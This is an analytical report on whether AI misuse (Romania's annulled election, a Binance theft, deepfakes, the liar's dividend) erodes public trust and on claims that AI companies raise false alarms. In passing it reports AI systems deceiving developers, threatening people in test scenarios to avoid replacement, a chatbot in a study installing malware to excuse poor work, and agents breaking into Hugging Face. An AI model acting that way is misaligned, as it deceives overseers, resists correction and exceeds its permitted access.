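Romania has come closest to a national trust shock linked to AI. On November 24, 2024, Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent whom most polls had put in single digits, won the first round of the presidential election with 23% of the vote. He had declared no campaign spending and campaigned mainly on TikTok. Ten days later President Klaus Iohannis declassified intelligence reports about the online campaign. According to the intelligence services, about 25,000 TikTok accounts had become very active in the two weeks before the vote, and one user had paid $381,000 within a month to people who promoted Georgescu. Officials suspected Russia but published no direct proof.

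On December 6 the Constitutional Court annulled the whole election. It had confirmed the first-round result four days earlier, and Romanians abroad had already started voting in the runoff. The judges' reasons included undeclared funding and the hidden use of digital technologies and artificial intelligence.

AI seems to have played a small part. The declassified reports describe coordinated accounts, paid influencers and a recommendation algorithm that favored whatever was already popular, all of which campaigners could have used before generative AI existed. Later that month the Romanian investigative outlet Snoop reported that the tax authority had traced part of the influencer campaign to money from the National Liberal Party, a member of the governing coalition.

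Reactions to the ruling did not simply follow party interest. Prime Minister Marcel Ciolacu, who had finished third, called it the only correct solution. Georgescu called it a coup, but Elena Lasconi, the pro-European candidate who was due to face him in the runoff, also condemned it. In February 2025 US Vice President JD Vance told European leaders in Munich that a democracy was not very strong if a few hundred thousand dollars of foreign advertising could destroy it. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, raised the more technical objection that courts should not annul an election on classified intelligence alone and should state precisely the violations and the evidence for them.

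The authorities barred Georgescu from the May 2025 rerun. George Simion, a hard-right ally of his, won the first round with 41% of the vote but lost the runoff to Nicușor Dan, the centrist mayor of Bucharest, by 46% to 54%. Georgescu and Simion together had won 37% in the annulled vote, so the hard right gained about 4 points. Turnout rose from 53% in the annulled vote to 65% in the runoff, which suggests that Romanians were angry or worried but had not given up on elections. Simion then asked the court to annul the rerun too, alleging foreign interference and saying the reasons were the same as in December, but the judges unanimously refused. As in Pakistan, an official finding of real deception became a precedent for a much weaker accusation.

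Polls are a poor guide to how the affair affected trust. Romanians already had little trust in their parliament and parties, and the interference, the annulment and the ban on Georgescu came within four months, so a poll taken afterward can't separate their effects. Romanians argued about judges, parties, TikTok and Russia, and hardly at all about AI researchers.

### The Binance theft and other fraud

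In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. According to Binance's own investigation, months of preparation included sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool that belonged to Binance. Ori Segal, a security executive, argued in The Jerusalem Post that hijacking the tool was the only new element and that the attackers needed no AI for the other steps.

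The FBI blamed the theft on the same North Korean hackers it had accused of stealing $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit, in February 2025. The public therefore had a familiar culprit, and critics could also fault Binance for how it had secured its own tool. The theft was large and sudden enough to qualify as a disaster, but AI was a minor part of a story about North Korea and careless security. After Madoff's Ponzi scheme, clients withdrew billions from investment advisers who had no part in it, and customers may yet withdraw money from other exchanges in the same way. Even so, it would be odd for customers who distrust exchanges to also distrust people who test AI systems as a result.

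Most AI-enabled fraud is far less conspicuous. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center counted it separately for the first time in its report on 2025. About 22,000 complaints involved AI, with losses of nearly $900 million, or roughly 4% of the nearly $21 billion Americans reported losing to internet crime that year. The true figure could be much higher, since many victims never report fraud and others don't realize that the voice on the phone was cloned. But these losses were private and spread over a year, and no single one would change what the whole country thinks of AI.

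### Whether fakes make people doubt what is real

*Don't Panic Yet*, a review of the evidence on generative AI and elections, cites a survey of eight countries in which 84% of people were concerned about the use of AI to create fake content. WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* describes two experiments in 2020 with 5,724 Americans, in which deepfakes, realistic fake videos or recordings made with AI, deceived people about as often as other kinds of fake news did. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* reports on American and Dutch experiments in which deepfakes damaged politicians' reputations even among viewers who realized that the video was fake.

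The argument about later warnings depends more on whether fakes reduce belief in true information. Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick tested a version of this question in 2020 on 2,005 British adults, using a well-known deepfake in which Barack Obama appears to insult Donald Trump. Some participants saw only a short clip ending with the insult. Others saw the full video, in which the comedian Jordan Peele reveals that he is supplying the voice. Everyone then said whether Obama had ever insulted Trump in those words.

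The clips mostly left people unsure. Of those who saw the 4-second clip, 15% believed that Obama had said it and 35% did not know. Among people who saw the full video, 17% believed it and 28% did not know. People who were unsure also had less trust in news on social media. To estimate how much the clips lowered trust through uncertainty, Vaccari and Chadwick multiplied the two effects:

0.085 (increase in the share who were unsure) × −0.175 (difference in trust among people who were unsure) = −0.015

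A drop of 0.015 is tiny on a four-point scale. The second number is only a correlation, because the researchers could not randomly assign people to be unsure. Every participant saw a deepfake, so the experiment compares an unexplained deepfake with an explained one and can't show the effect of seeing a deepfake versus not seeing one.

Warnings about deepfakes had a larger effect than this. *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow, 2022) reports two online experiments run in 2020. In one, 1,396 Americans watched an actor playing a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. Half saw the real recording and half saw a deepfake of it. Half of each group also saw a warning above the video that computers can now make people appear to say things they never said. The warning did not say that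 this video was fake.

Participants then rated on a seven-point scale how strongly they agreed that the video was a deepfake. The warning raised the rating by 0.5 points for the deepfake and by 0.73 points for the real recording. The difference between these increases could be due to chance, so the warning made people more suspicious without making them better at spotting the fake.

The other experiment used a real politician. In a 2002 debate, the Republican Mitt Romney promised to protect a woman's right to choose an abortion, an unusual position for his party. The researchers showed this clip to 1,925 people who knew that he was a Republican. Without the warning, 24% thought it was a deepfake, compared with 35% with the warning. The warning also lowered the share who said Romney had ever supported access to abortion by 14 percentage points.

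Ternovski and colleagues put the warning directly above the clip, but most people read about deepfakes in the news and may not see a disputed video until weeks later. The warning's effect might fade in that time, or grow as similar stories accumulate.

*Misinformation does not reduce trust in accurate search results* (Williams-Ceci, Macy and Naaman, 2024) reports a similar result from three experiments in 2022, in which 3,196 Americans looked at imitation search pages about COVID-19. On some pages, the researchers had replaced one of the top three results with a blatantly false one. Only 2.6% of the people who saw a false result chose it, and seeing it made no measurable difference to how much they trusted the accurate results around it.

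In the third experiment, some of the 1,200 participants also saw a banner at the top of the page. A banner saying that the sources' reputations were unknown lowered trust in accurate results from 2.72 to 2.47 on a five-point scale. Google's own banner, which said that results were changing quickly, had no effect. Too few people rated the false results to show whether the first banner also lowered trust in those.

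Williams-Ceci and colleagues note that their participants were younger and more liberal than the American public, and that 85% of those in the first experiment supported vaccination. People with less trust in medicine might have reacted differently, and subtler falsehoods might do more harm than claims that COVID-19 was a hoax. Still, participants' trust fell after they saw a vague caution but not after they saw a page containing an obvious lie.

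The wording of a warning seems to affect how readers respond. In an American experiment, an article that stressed the dangers of disinformation made readers see it as a greater threat and increased their support for heavily restrictive regulation. A balanced article, which also described the limits of disinformation's effects, made them see it as a smaller threat. Warnings attached to particular items can also work. In two experiments with 7,579 Americans, published in 2025, every label that researchers put on misleading AI-generated images reduced belief in them. Those experiments focused on misleading images, though, while the harm found in the earlier experiments was reduced belief in real information.

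After a large disinformation campaign, officials and researchers would truthfully tell the public that AI can fake almost anything. The evidence so far suggests that these warnings could do more to discredit genuine evidence later than the fakes would.

### The liar's dividend

Liars can also exploit the doubt. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested whether politicians gain support by dismissing true stories about themselves as fake. In five experiments between February 2021 and November 2022, 15,287 Americans read or watched reports of real scandals, in which one of four retired politicians had made an insensitive or embarrassing remark. Some then saw an invented reply from the politician. One reply called the story false and said that nobody can tell what is true these days. Another also called it false but blamed the politician's opponents and appealed to supporters.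 A control group saw no reply.

When the scandal appeared as text, both replies raised support for the politician, by an average of 0.17 standard deviations for the appeal to uncertainty and 0.21 for the attack on opponents. In the first experiment, 44% of people who had read no reply opposed the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who had read a reply. The replies also raised support among people who favored the other party. In the last experiment, the share who believed the politician had made the remark fell from 44% to about 35%, although earlier experiments with a vaguer question showed no clear change in belief.

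Calling a video a deepfake gained the politician no support in three of four tests. The exception was the version that attacked opponents, which raised support by 0.14 standard deviations in November 2022. That test came just after an election, when partisan feeling may have been stronger. More people also knew about deepfakes by then; the share who had never heard of them had fallen from 22% to 8% since the first experiment. Newer AI tools have made convincing video much easier to produce, so the protection that video offered in 2021 may have weakened.

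The experiments leave some doubt about how much of the liar's dividend comes from new technology. Calling a true story "fake news" gained politicians 0.10 standard deviations more support than apologizing, but its small advantage over a plain denial could be due to chance. Politicians were denying true stories long before deepfakes existed. Schiff and colleagues also expected the replies to reduce trust in the media, but they did not do so compared with silence. Trust was already low, since only 23% to 33% of control-group participants said they trusted the media. In a further experiment, fact-checking could eliminate the politician's gain.

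One false denial therefore helps the person who makes it but does little measurable damage to trust in general. A single-session experiment can't show what hundreds of such denials might do over several years.

### Whether one AI system's wrongdoing changes views of all of them

If people treat all AI systems as alike, a disaster involving one product could affect how they see the rest. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) tested this with 720 Americans. Each participant read about an office assistant, either a chatbot or a human. In one version, the assistant deliberately installed malicious software on company equipment to have an excuse for falling behind, and coworkers suffered as a result. In the other, it installed ordinary software and nothing went wrong. Participants then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how likely the assistant, and assistants of that kind in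 general, were to behave immorally, for instance by doing something illegal against orders.

| Whom participants rated | After the ordinary act | After the harmful act | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot in the story | 2.63 | 4.53 | 1.90 |
| Chatbot assistants in general | 2.74 | 3.93 | 1.19 |
| The human in the story | 2.67 | 5.30 | 2.63 |
| Human assistants in general | 2.67 | 3.49 | 0.82 |

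Suspicion of chatbots in general rose more than 60% as much as suspicion of the chatbot that misbehaved. For humans, the figure was about 30%. Suspicion of the wider group rose by 1.19 for chatbots and 0.82 for humans, a difference not quite large enough to rule out chance. A second experiment with 684 people gave the assistant a name, Ezal, and asked about all AIs and all humans. One AI's misconduct still lowered opinions of AIs in general, but one human's misconduct did not lower opinions of humans in general. Manoli and colleagues suggest that people think AIs are more alike than humans are. They also cite 13 earlier experiments by Chiara Longoni and others, with more than 3,000 participants. In those experiments, one algorithm's wrong decision about welfare benefits reduced confidence in other algorithms more than a human official's mistake reduced confidence in other officials.

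These results are bad news for AI companies, but they do not support the fear that later warnings will fail. The chatbot in the story harmed people without anyone telling it to, so it resembles a misaligned system more than a misused one. People who read about it became more willing to believe that other AI systems would behave badly, which would make a warning about misaligned AI easier to believe.

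People can also shift blame from the person who misused AI to the technology. In American studies of AI in election campaigns, which had 7,635 participants in total, people strongly disliked deceptive uses such as deepfakes. Learning about these uses increased support for stopping AI development altogether but hardly lowered opinions of the party responsible. A voter who reacts this way is angry with AI itself and already half believes a researcher who says that AI is dangerous.

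None of these experiments measured trust in the people who study AI. The closest evidence comes from the experiment in which an unfamiliar health department lost trust because of another source's mistake. Researchers at an AI company might lose trust in the same way if people see them as part of the product, but the experiments on chatbots can't show whether they would.

Outside the laboratory, familiarity with AI has so far raised trust more than any spillover from misuse has lowered it. In August 2024, 64% of Americans had little or no confidence that information from AI was reliable. Two years later the figure was 49%, according to AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a poll of 1,036 adults by an American research center. Deepfakes and AI-enabled fraud spread during those two years, but far more people were also using chatbots.

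### Giving up on telling true from false

Some writers fear a reaction more general than distrust, in which people give up on telling true from false after too many failures or too much contradictory information. This is called epistemic learned helplessness. The name comes from experiments in the 1960s, in which dogs that had received electric shocks they could not stop later made little effort to escape shocks they could have avoided. Psychologists called this learned helplessness. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes a related danger, "epistemic erosion", in which AI-generated content makes truth increasingly hard to distinguish from fiction.

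The blogger Scott Alexander, who popularized the phrase "epistemic learned helplessness" in 2013, used it for a more sensible habit. He had noticed that he could find a persuasive argument for almost any theory of ancient history, including theories that contradicted each other, so he stopped letting persuasive arguments change his mind. He thought this was often wise for people who can't check a claim themselves, because it protects them from cranks. But it would also keep them from being persuaded by a correct but unfamiliar argument about misaligned AI.

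American polls since 2020 show no increase in the share of people who say they cannot tell what is true. That share should have risen if many people were giving up on trying to tell.

| Share of American adults who | 2019 | 2020 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find it difficult to know whether information is true | 47% | 30% | 28% | 28% |
| Find it difficult to get facts on subjects that interest them | 32% | 21% | 18% | 22% |
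| Are very likely to accept something as fact if they have seen a photograph or video of it | not asked | 34% | 33% | 29% |
| Are very likely to accept something as fact if scientists have verified it | 55% | 63% | 53% | 49% |

The steep improvement between 2019 and 2020 is suspicious, because answers to several related questions changed by similar amounts within a year. The pollsters may have changed how they ran the survey. From 2020 on, the share who find it difficult to know what is true barely moved, even though convincing fakes became cheap to make in those years. The share who found it difficult to know whether election information was true also changed little, from 38% in 2020 to 34% in 2024 and 37% in 2026, when AP-NORC asked about the midterm elections.

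People may be wrong about their own abilities. Someone who confidently dismisses real videos as fake would tell a pollster that it is easy to know what is true. In the Romney experiment, the warning reduced the share of people who were undecided about the clip from 46% to 41%. Most of the people it affected reached a definite but wrong conclusion rather than giving up. In the essential-oils experiment, the warning instead raised the undecided share among people who saw the deepfake from 32% to 39%, which is closer to helplessness.

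The lower half of the table is more worrying. Photographs and videos persuade somewhat fewer people than they did in 2020, although the drop is close to the poll's margin of error of about 4 points. The drop for verification by scientists is larger, but the pandemic temporarily raised trust in scientists in 2020, and the decline since 2019 is only 6 points. AP-NORC did not test whether AI caused either change. More Americans think AI will make it harder (34%) than easier (22%) to know what information about the government is true.

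People also show signs of news fatigue. In 2026, 64% said they had at some point felt the need to limit how much news about government and politics they followed, up from 59% in 2024. For crime news, the figure fell from 50% to 47%. People who avoid the news do not necessarily believe that the truth cannot be known, and they might still pay attention to a serious warning.

Present evidence doesn't establish that AI misuse has caused epistemic learned helplessness, in which people give up trying to tell what is true, though it may do so in the future. The data come mainly from one country and can't rule out a small group of people who have given up completely.

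### When the evidence of misalignment can be called fake

Doubt about particular items is enough to cause trouble, even if general trust holds up. The logs, transcripts and written reasoning that might reveal misalignment are all text, and the liar's dividend was largest for text. Anyone can type a convincing transcript in a few minutes, with or without AI. Few people know what a genuine log looks like, whereas viewers of a politician's video can at least recognize the face and the place.

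If an employee leaks a transcript in which a company's AI system plans to deceive its developers, the company can call it a forgery, as the politicians in the experiments did. Outsiders will have little to compare it with because the originals are on the company's computers. A forgery claim can also be an honest mistake. In 2021, police in Pennsylvania accused a woman of making a deepfake of high school cheerleaders vaping. Video experts found no sign of manipulation, and the arresting officer admitted that he had relied on his "naked eye". Doubt about important evidence can have serious consequences. In Gabon, claims that a video of the president looking healthy was a deepfake helped provoke an attempted coup.

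A true document is weaker evidence when forgeries are common, and the earlier formula for updating beliefs shows by how much. Suppose people think there is a 10% chance that the system has tried to deceive its developers, and an 80% chance that a damning transcript would come out if it had. If forgeries are so rare that such a transcript would appear only 2% of the time when the system was innocent, seeing one raises their belief to 82%. If forgeries are common enough to make that 30% of the time, the same transcript raises their belief to only 23%, below the 30% at which people in the earlier example supported costly action. They are reasoning correctly in both cases, whereas someone who had given up on judging evidence would stay at 10% whatever came out.

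A company that releases transcripts of its own system misbehaving can hardly call them forged, and outsiders have less reason to, since a company that faked transcripts would normally do so to look good. If the system has harmed someone outside the company, the victim will have separate records, much as commercial satellite pictures supported the American claims about Russian troops. Misbehavior is hardest to prove when it happens inside an organization that denies the problem and holds the only records.

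Proving that an AI transcript is genuine would not settle what it means. Romney's clip was real, and viewers could be sure he wasn't reading someone else's script. An AI system, however, may produce an alarming statement because a researcher set up a situation to provoke it or because a user asked it to play a villain. Skeptics can then accept that the transcript is genuine and still say that the company or the researcher staged the danger.

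## The charge that AI companies raise false alarms

Skeptics who accept that an alarming transcript is genuine can still say that the company staged the danger. In 2026, many commentators complained more broadly that AI companies keep announcing dangers that never arrive, and profit from doing so. No misuse disaster prompted this complaint, so a warning about misaligned AI would meet some distrust even without such a disaster.

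### Why the two parts are stronger together

The charge makes two claims, that the alarms are false and that the companies gain from raising them, and each is weak by itself. Most tornado warnings are false alarms, but people still respond to the warnings because forecasters gain nothing from a false one. A roofer who warns that a roof is about to leak will profit from the repair and may still be right.

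Together, the two parts suggest that the companies would issue warnings whether or not the danger was real. In the earlier worked example, a trusted warning raised people's belief in a danger from 10% to 47%. If people think an AI company is equally likely to warn whether or not the danger is real, their belief stays at 10% after its warning. Critics therefore need to show only that the company's warnings are uninformative, not that the danger is imaginary.

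The British campaign Pull the Plug published one of the bluntest versions of this charge. *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026) lists years of alarms about lost jobs and loss of control and says that none has come true. When a company announces a new catastrophe, Jones says he can't tell whether it is real or whether the company is about to sell shares. Yet he calls the threat "very real" and complains that the companies' constant exaggeration makes people take it less seriously.

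Critics also point to the companies' conduct. Newport, in *Dear AI Companies*, imagines Ford announcing that its trucks may burst into flames and that the company can do nothing to prevent it while less cautious carmakers exist. Ukraine's president doubted the American warning in 2021 for a similar reason.

### From GPT-2 to the warnings of 2026

Accounts of this charge usually begin with GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any text a user gave it. In February 2019, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* announced that the company would release only a much smaller version because of "concerns about malicious applications". OpenAI feared that people would use the full model for misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive posts and phishing. It called the decision an experiment and wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today".

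KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) shows that OpenAI was accused of hype within weeks of its decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model. The digital rights group EFF warned against hinting at dangers without backing them up. News coverage dropped OpenAI's hedges and described the research as "too dangerous to release", a phrase The Gradient's *OpenAI* traces to the media. Britain's caveat about the safety of beef was lost in a similar way, although its loss made the danger seem smaller rather than larger.

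OpenAI then released larger versions in stages and published the full model in November 2019. By then, readers had given the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next largest version, so withholding the full model achieved little. Outside researchers had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, but OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It expected more misuse once such models wrote more coherently.

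In March 2023, Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and many researchers publicly called for a pause in developing more powerful AI systems. No company paused, and Musk founded a new AI company that year. In May, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a one-sentence public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war but gave no date, probability or mechanism.

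In 2024 and 2025, companies and outside researchers published tests in which models misled their developers or, in invented workplace scenarios, threatened people to avoid being replaced. Unlike the earlier warnings, these tests recorded behavior that had occurred. But the researchers had built the situations, so critics could accept the results and still doubt that models would behave this way in ordinary use.

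The warnings of 2026 were more frequent and more specific. In May, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said there was a more than 60% chance that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). In June, he and Marina Favaro reported that Claude, the company's model, wrote more than 80% of the code going into Anthropic's systems. Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic was urging an industrywide pause just as it prepared to go public at a valuation of almost $1 trillion. Anthropic itself was more conditional, saying that slowing down would likely be a good thing if it could be done effectively.

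In September, around the time the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, his former colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

Amodei and Clark had both signed the GPT-2 announcement seven years earlier, and critics remembered it. In *Some of All Fears*, Sharp (2026) responded to the botnet warning by recalling that Amodei had once thought GPT-2 too dangerous to release, but did not mention OpenAI's doubts about the decision to withhold it.

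### Hype, distraction and regulatory capture

Critics agree that the warnings serve the companies but disagree about how. Some say the warnings are advertising. The historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that relies on hype and adds to it. Richard Seymour applies the term to AI in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), arguing that a machine powerful enough to kill everyone also sounds worth an enormous investment. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* quotes an earlier, similar argument about OpenAI by the journalist Brian Merchant. After Anthropic's June report, Abeba Birhane of Trinity College Dublin called the company's warning a "clever marketing trick" (Brennan, 2026, *Anthropic AI warning dismissed by Trinity expert as ‘clever marketing trick’*).

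Serazio (2026) makes the most careful version of the charge in a Fortune article, *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, arguing that the warnings help to sell AI whether or not the speakers intend this, and that a warning can be true and still be advertising. Seymour also accepts that Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say.

The warnings have not frightened investors off. Serazio points out that hundreds of billions of dollars have gone into AI since the 2023 appeal for a moratorium. But the companies' products also improved greatly in those years, and nobody has shown that investment would have been lower without the warnings. Other industries' behavior counts against the theory. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for the German watchdog AlgorithmWatch, observes that nuclear companies always played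 down the risk of catastrophe. He takes this as a sign of how new the AI companies' strategy is, but it may instead show that frightening people is usually bad for business.

Kayser-Bril himself thinks AI companies draw attention to future dangers to distract from evidence of harm, as tobacco companies did by asking for more research. In 2021 the European Commission's documents on AI risk discussed proven problems and never mentioned the collapse of society. By September 2023 the Commission's president was repeating the language of the extinction statement and praising the voluntary rules that American companies had designed. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) names data centers and AI weapons as the neglected problems. In *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself*, written for Semafor, Albergotti (2026) worries more about economic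 and social upheaval.

The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the distraction theory in three online experiments with 10,800 participants, published in 2025. Reading about extinction made people more worried about it but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation, which concerned them more than extinction throughout. The experiments can't establish the effect of years of headlines, because they tested only a single reading. Lawmakers also have less time than survey participants, so warnings about extinction could still distract them. However, the European Union was negotiating its AI Act during the 2023 appeals, and the Act became law in 2024 with rules against discrimination and other present harms as well as extra duties for the makers of the most powerful models.

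The third theory is regulatory capture, in which companies get rules written to shut out their rivals. Jones suspects this when AI companies ask for regulation, since a large company can afford compliance costs that would ruin a small one. Scientific American raised a related problem with Anthropic's June warning, in which Anthropic called for a slowdown while it was one of the leading companies. A pause that held every company in its current position would preserve Anthropic's lead.

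The companies' responses to proposed laws mostly contradict this theory. In 2024 a California bill, SB 1047, would have required safety tests for models that cost more than $100 million to train. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes and then cautiously favored it, so the theory fits Anthropic better than the other three. But the bill exempted small developers, so it would have been a poor way to drive them out of the market.

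The theories also conflict. A company that wants to distract politicians hopes to avoid strict rules, while one that seeks regulatory capture wants them. A company might try each at different times, but a critic who accepts both theories can explain anything it does. The critic can call its support for a law regulatory capture and treat its opposition to one as a sign that its talk of extinction was a distraction.

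### What Alexander and Amodei reply

Scott Alexander, the blogger who popularized the phrase "epistemic learned helplessness", calls all three theories "clearly false" in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) and gives three reasons.

Alexander's first reason is that experts outside the big companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for work that made modern AI possible, now campaign about the risks of AI. The third winner, Yann LeCun, who runs a $3 billion AI company, says he is not worried. Alexander also lists people who left AI companies to warn about them, including Daniel Kokotajlo, who refused to sign a non-disparagement clause at OpenAI when this could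 have cost him $2 million.

This is good evidence against the idea that the companies invented the fear. It is weaker evidence that outsiders and insiders are equally worried, because Alexander gives no matching survey of company staff. His claim that Hinton had no tie to a major AI company is also hard to reconcile with his own account of Hinton leaving Google in 2023. The outsiders matter most for the earlier arithmetic, because even if a company's warning carries no information, people can still reach 47% by listening to academics they trust.

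Second, Alexander argues that the leaders of AI companies held these views before they had anything to sell. Amodei was debating the risk from superintelligence in October 2013, when he did not work in technology. In a 2017 interview, while employed at OpenAI, he said that he feared an arms race in which companies neglected safety, and that he hoped to get them to cooperate. This makes a plot very unlikely, but it doesn't refute Serazio's argument, which allows that the leaders are completely sincere. Seymour could add that such fears were part of the reason for founding OpenAI, so for some leaders the belief and the business developed together.

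Alexander's remaining reason is that such plots would be "incredibly dumb". The warnings do seem to hurt the companies. Executives have made plans for a public revolt against AI, and one of OpenAI's policy chiefs has asked the industry to tone down its rhetoric. But a company might still adopt a foolish strategy, so this is the weakest of the three reasons.

Amodei gave a different reply in August 2026, quoted in Willison (2026). He agreed that the public has a negative view of AI but denied that warnings were the main cause. In his view, people have distrusted companies, governments and the technology industry for decades and expect each new product to harm them. He wrote that curing cancer would help but an upbeat advertising campaign would not, because most people now think it is deceptive to say that AI will cure cancer. He thought the most accurate criticism of AI companies was that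 they had not yet delivered on their big promises.

Americans' confidence in their institutions has been declining for a long time, which supports his claim that the distrust is old. But he was answering the accusation that his warnings had made AI unpopular. Jones and Birhane instead say the warnings are not credible, and an old, general distrust of companies would make that problem worse.

### Sorting the past warnings

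Critics often count any feared harm that has not happened as a false alarm, but this confuses three different cases. A false alarm is a warning about a danger that does not exist. A precaution can be sensible when taken and still prove unnecessary, like going to a storm shelter when the tornado misses. And a warning can help prevent the harm, which then makes the warning look mistaken.

CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* ignores this last possibility when it describes fear of AI as the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong. One of its examples is a magazine's 1964 announcement that an age of famine had begun. Farmers helped prevent famine on that scale by adopting higher-yielding wheat and rice, with support from governments that took the danger seriously.

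This table sorts a sample of warnings by outcome as of December 2026. It includes Hinton's prediction about radiologists, which critics often cite even though it was about jobs.

| Warning | Outcome so far | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 2016, Hinton: AI will outdo radiologists within five years, so stop training them | More American radiologists, and still a shortage | Not borne out |
| 2019, OpenAI: people could misuse GPT-2 on a large scale | No strong evidence of misuse by the full release | Not borne out |
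| 2019, OpenAI: such technology makes fake content and disinformation cheaper | Propagandists and thieves use later models | Borne out |
| 2023, company heads and others: AI poses a risk of extinction | No date given | Impossible to score |
| 2024–25, published tests: models may deceive people or break rules | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 | Partly borne out |
| 2025, Amodei: half of entry-level office jobs could go within one to five years | No large effect on employment yet | Open until 2030 |
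| May 2026, Clark: AI will probably train its successor by the end of 2028 | Not yet | Open until 2029 |
| September 2026, Amodei: agents may be able to seize the internet in 6 to 12 months | Not yet | Open until September 2027 |
| September 2026, Hubinger: more than a 10% chance of extinction within a decade | Not yet | Open until 2036 |

This list is too short and hand-picked to yield a false alarm ratio, but most of the warnings that critics describe as failed either have not reached their predicted date or never had one. Jones's claim that none has come to pass is wrong about misuse and premature about jobs. The Hugging Face case is arguable, because Sharp thinks safety organizations reported it too dramatically and notes that the damage was very limited.

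Hinton's prediction was a false alarm, and it would have done harm if hospitals had followed his advice. According to AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), the number of radiologists in the United States rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, and hospitals still could not find enough.

OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-2 is better described as an unnecessary precaution. While OpenAI was holding the model back, it could have credited the delay for the lack of misuse, but no disaster followed after it published the full model. In March 2025 OpenAI argued that its concerns had proved overblown. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI's former head of policy research, Miles Brundage, accused the company of rewriting history. He thought an immediate release would probably have turned out fine, but that nobody could responsibly have assumed so with the information available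 in 2019. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) discusses an essay in which Clark argued in 2024 that a person can be right about what will happen and still get the timing wrong. By then anyone could train a model of GPT-2's class for about $20.

No AI warning has yet clearly prevented harm. The best candidate is Anthropic's decision in spring 2026 to withhold its Mythos model, which it considered too powerful for public release. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's warning over AI self-improvement has a hidden message* describes that decision as possible marketing. If criminals would have used the model for a wave of break-ins, withholding it did a great deal of good. Outsiders can't know whether that would have happened, so they will judge the decision largely by what they already think of Anthropic.

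Warnings that give a probability are the hardest to judge. Suppose someone thinks the risk of human extinction over the decade is equally likely to be 10%, as Hubinger's figure implies, or practically zero. If humanity is still here in 2036, that person's belief in the 10% figure should fall only from 50% to 47%, because survival was likely under both views. Many people will still call the warning a false alarm, and if extinction does happen, nobody will be left to credit Hubinger for it.

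### Faster progress than most people expected

Forecasts of what AI will be able to do are easier to check, and they count against the idea that the industry greatly exaggerates its products. Todd (2026) scored 18 months of these forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, who have the best records of predicting world events, were among those who underestimated progress most. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July. In the survey of researchers that Alexander cites, the typical respondent expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics around 2054. Todd writes that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026.

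Company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that when they said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to 18 months. Amodei's prediction in March 2025 that AI would soon write 90% of code fits this pattern. AI Forecast Ledger marks it as missed because the date passed, but by June 2026 AI was writing more than 80% of the code at Anthropic.

The ledger's overall record is less flattering, since four of its five settled forecasts were wrong. But the site collects the loudest predictions, which tend to be the boldest, such as Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Kokotajlo also expected progress too soon. He helped write *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very fast progress toward superintelligence. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked its numbers in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that progress had run at about 65%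 of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to 75%. The people who warn most loudly about AI have therefore tended to expect developments too soon, while nearly everyone else expected them too late.

This evidence doesn't settle whether the warnings of *harm* are right. To cause a catastrophe, AI has to become powerful, behave badly or serve someone who does, and overcome whatever people do to stop it. Todd's scores concern only whether AI is becoming powerful. AI has advanced faster than most forecasters expected, yet Todd finds no large effect on employment or economic output, which shows that capability can grow quickly without causing comparable harm. Sharp's main objection is that those who give the warnings assume people will be unable to respond, and benchmark scores can't test that assumption.

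Seymour objects more fundamentally that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat has, so talk of an AI pursuing hidden aims mistakes a description of its behavior for its cause. But a warning about misalignment doesn't depend on the system having an inner life. The definition at the start of this report includes harmful habits that nobody would call a plan, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face whatever was going on inside them.

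### What a misuse disaster would do to the charge

A large AI-enabled fraud would partly support both AI companies and their critics. OpenAI listed impersonation and phishing among its fears in 2019, so its warnings about misuse would seem more credible. The distraction theory would also seem more credible, because critics could say, with some truth, that executives had talked about extinction while criminals used their products to rob people.

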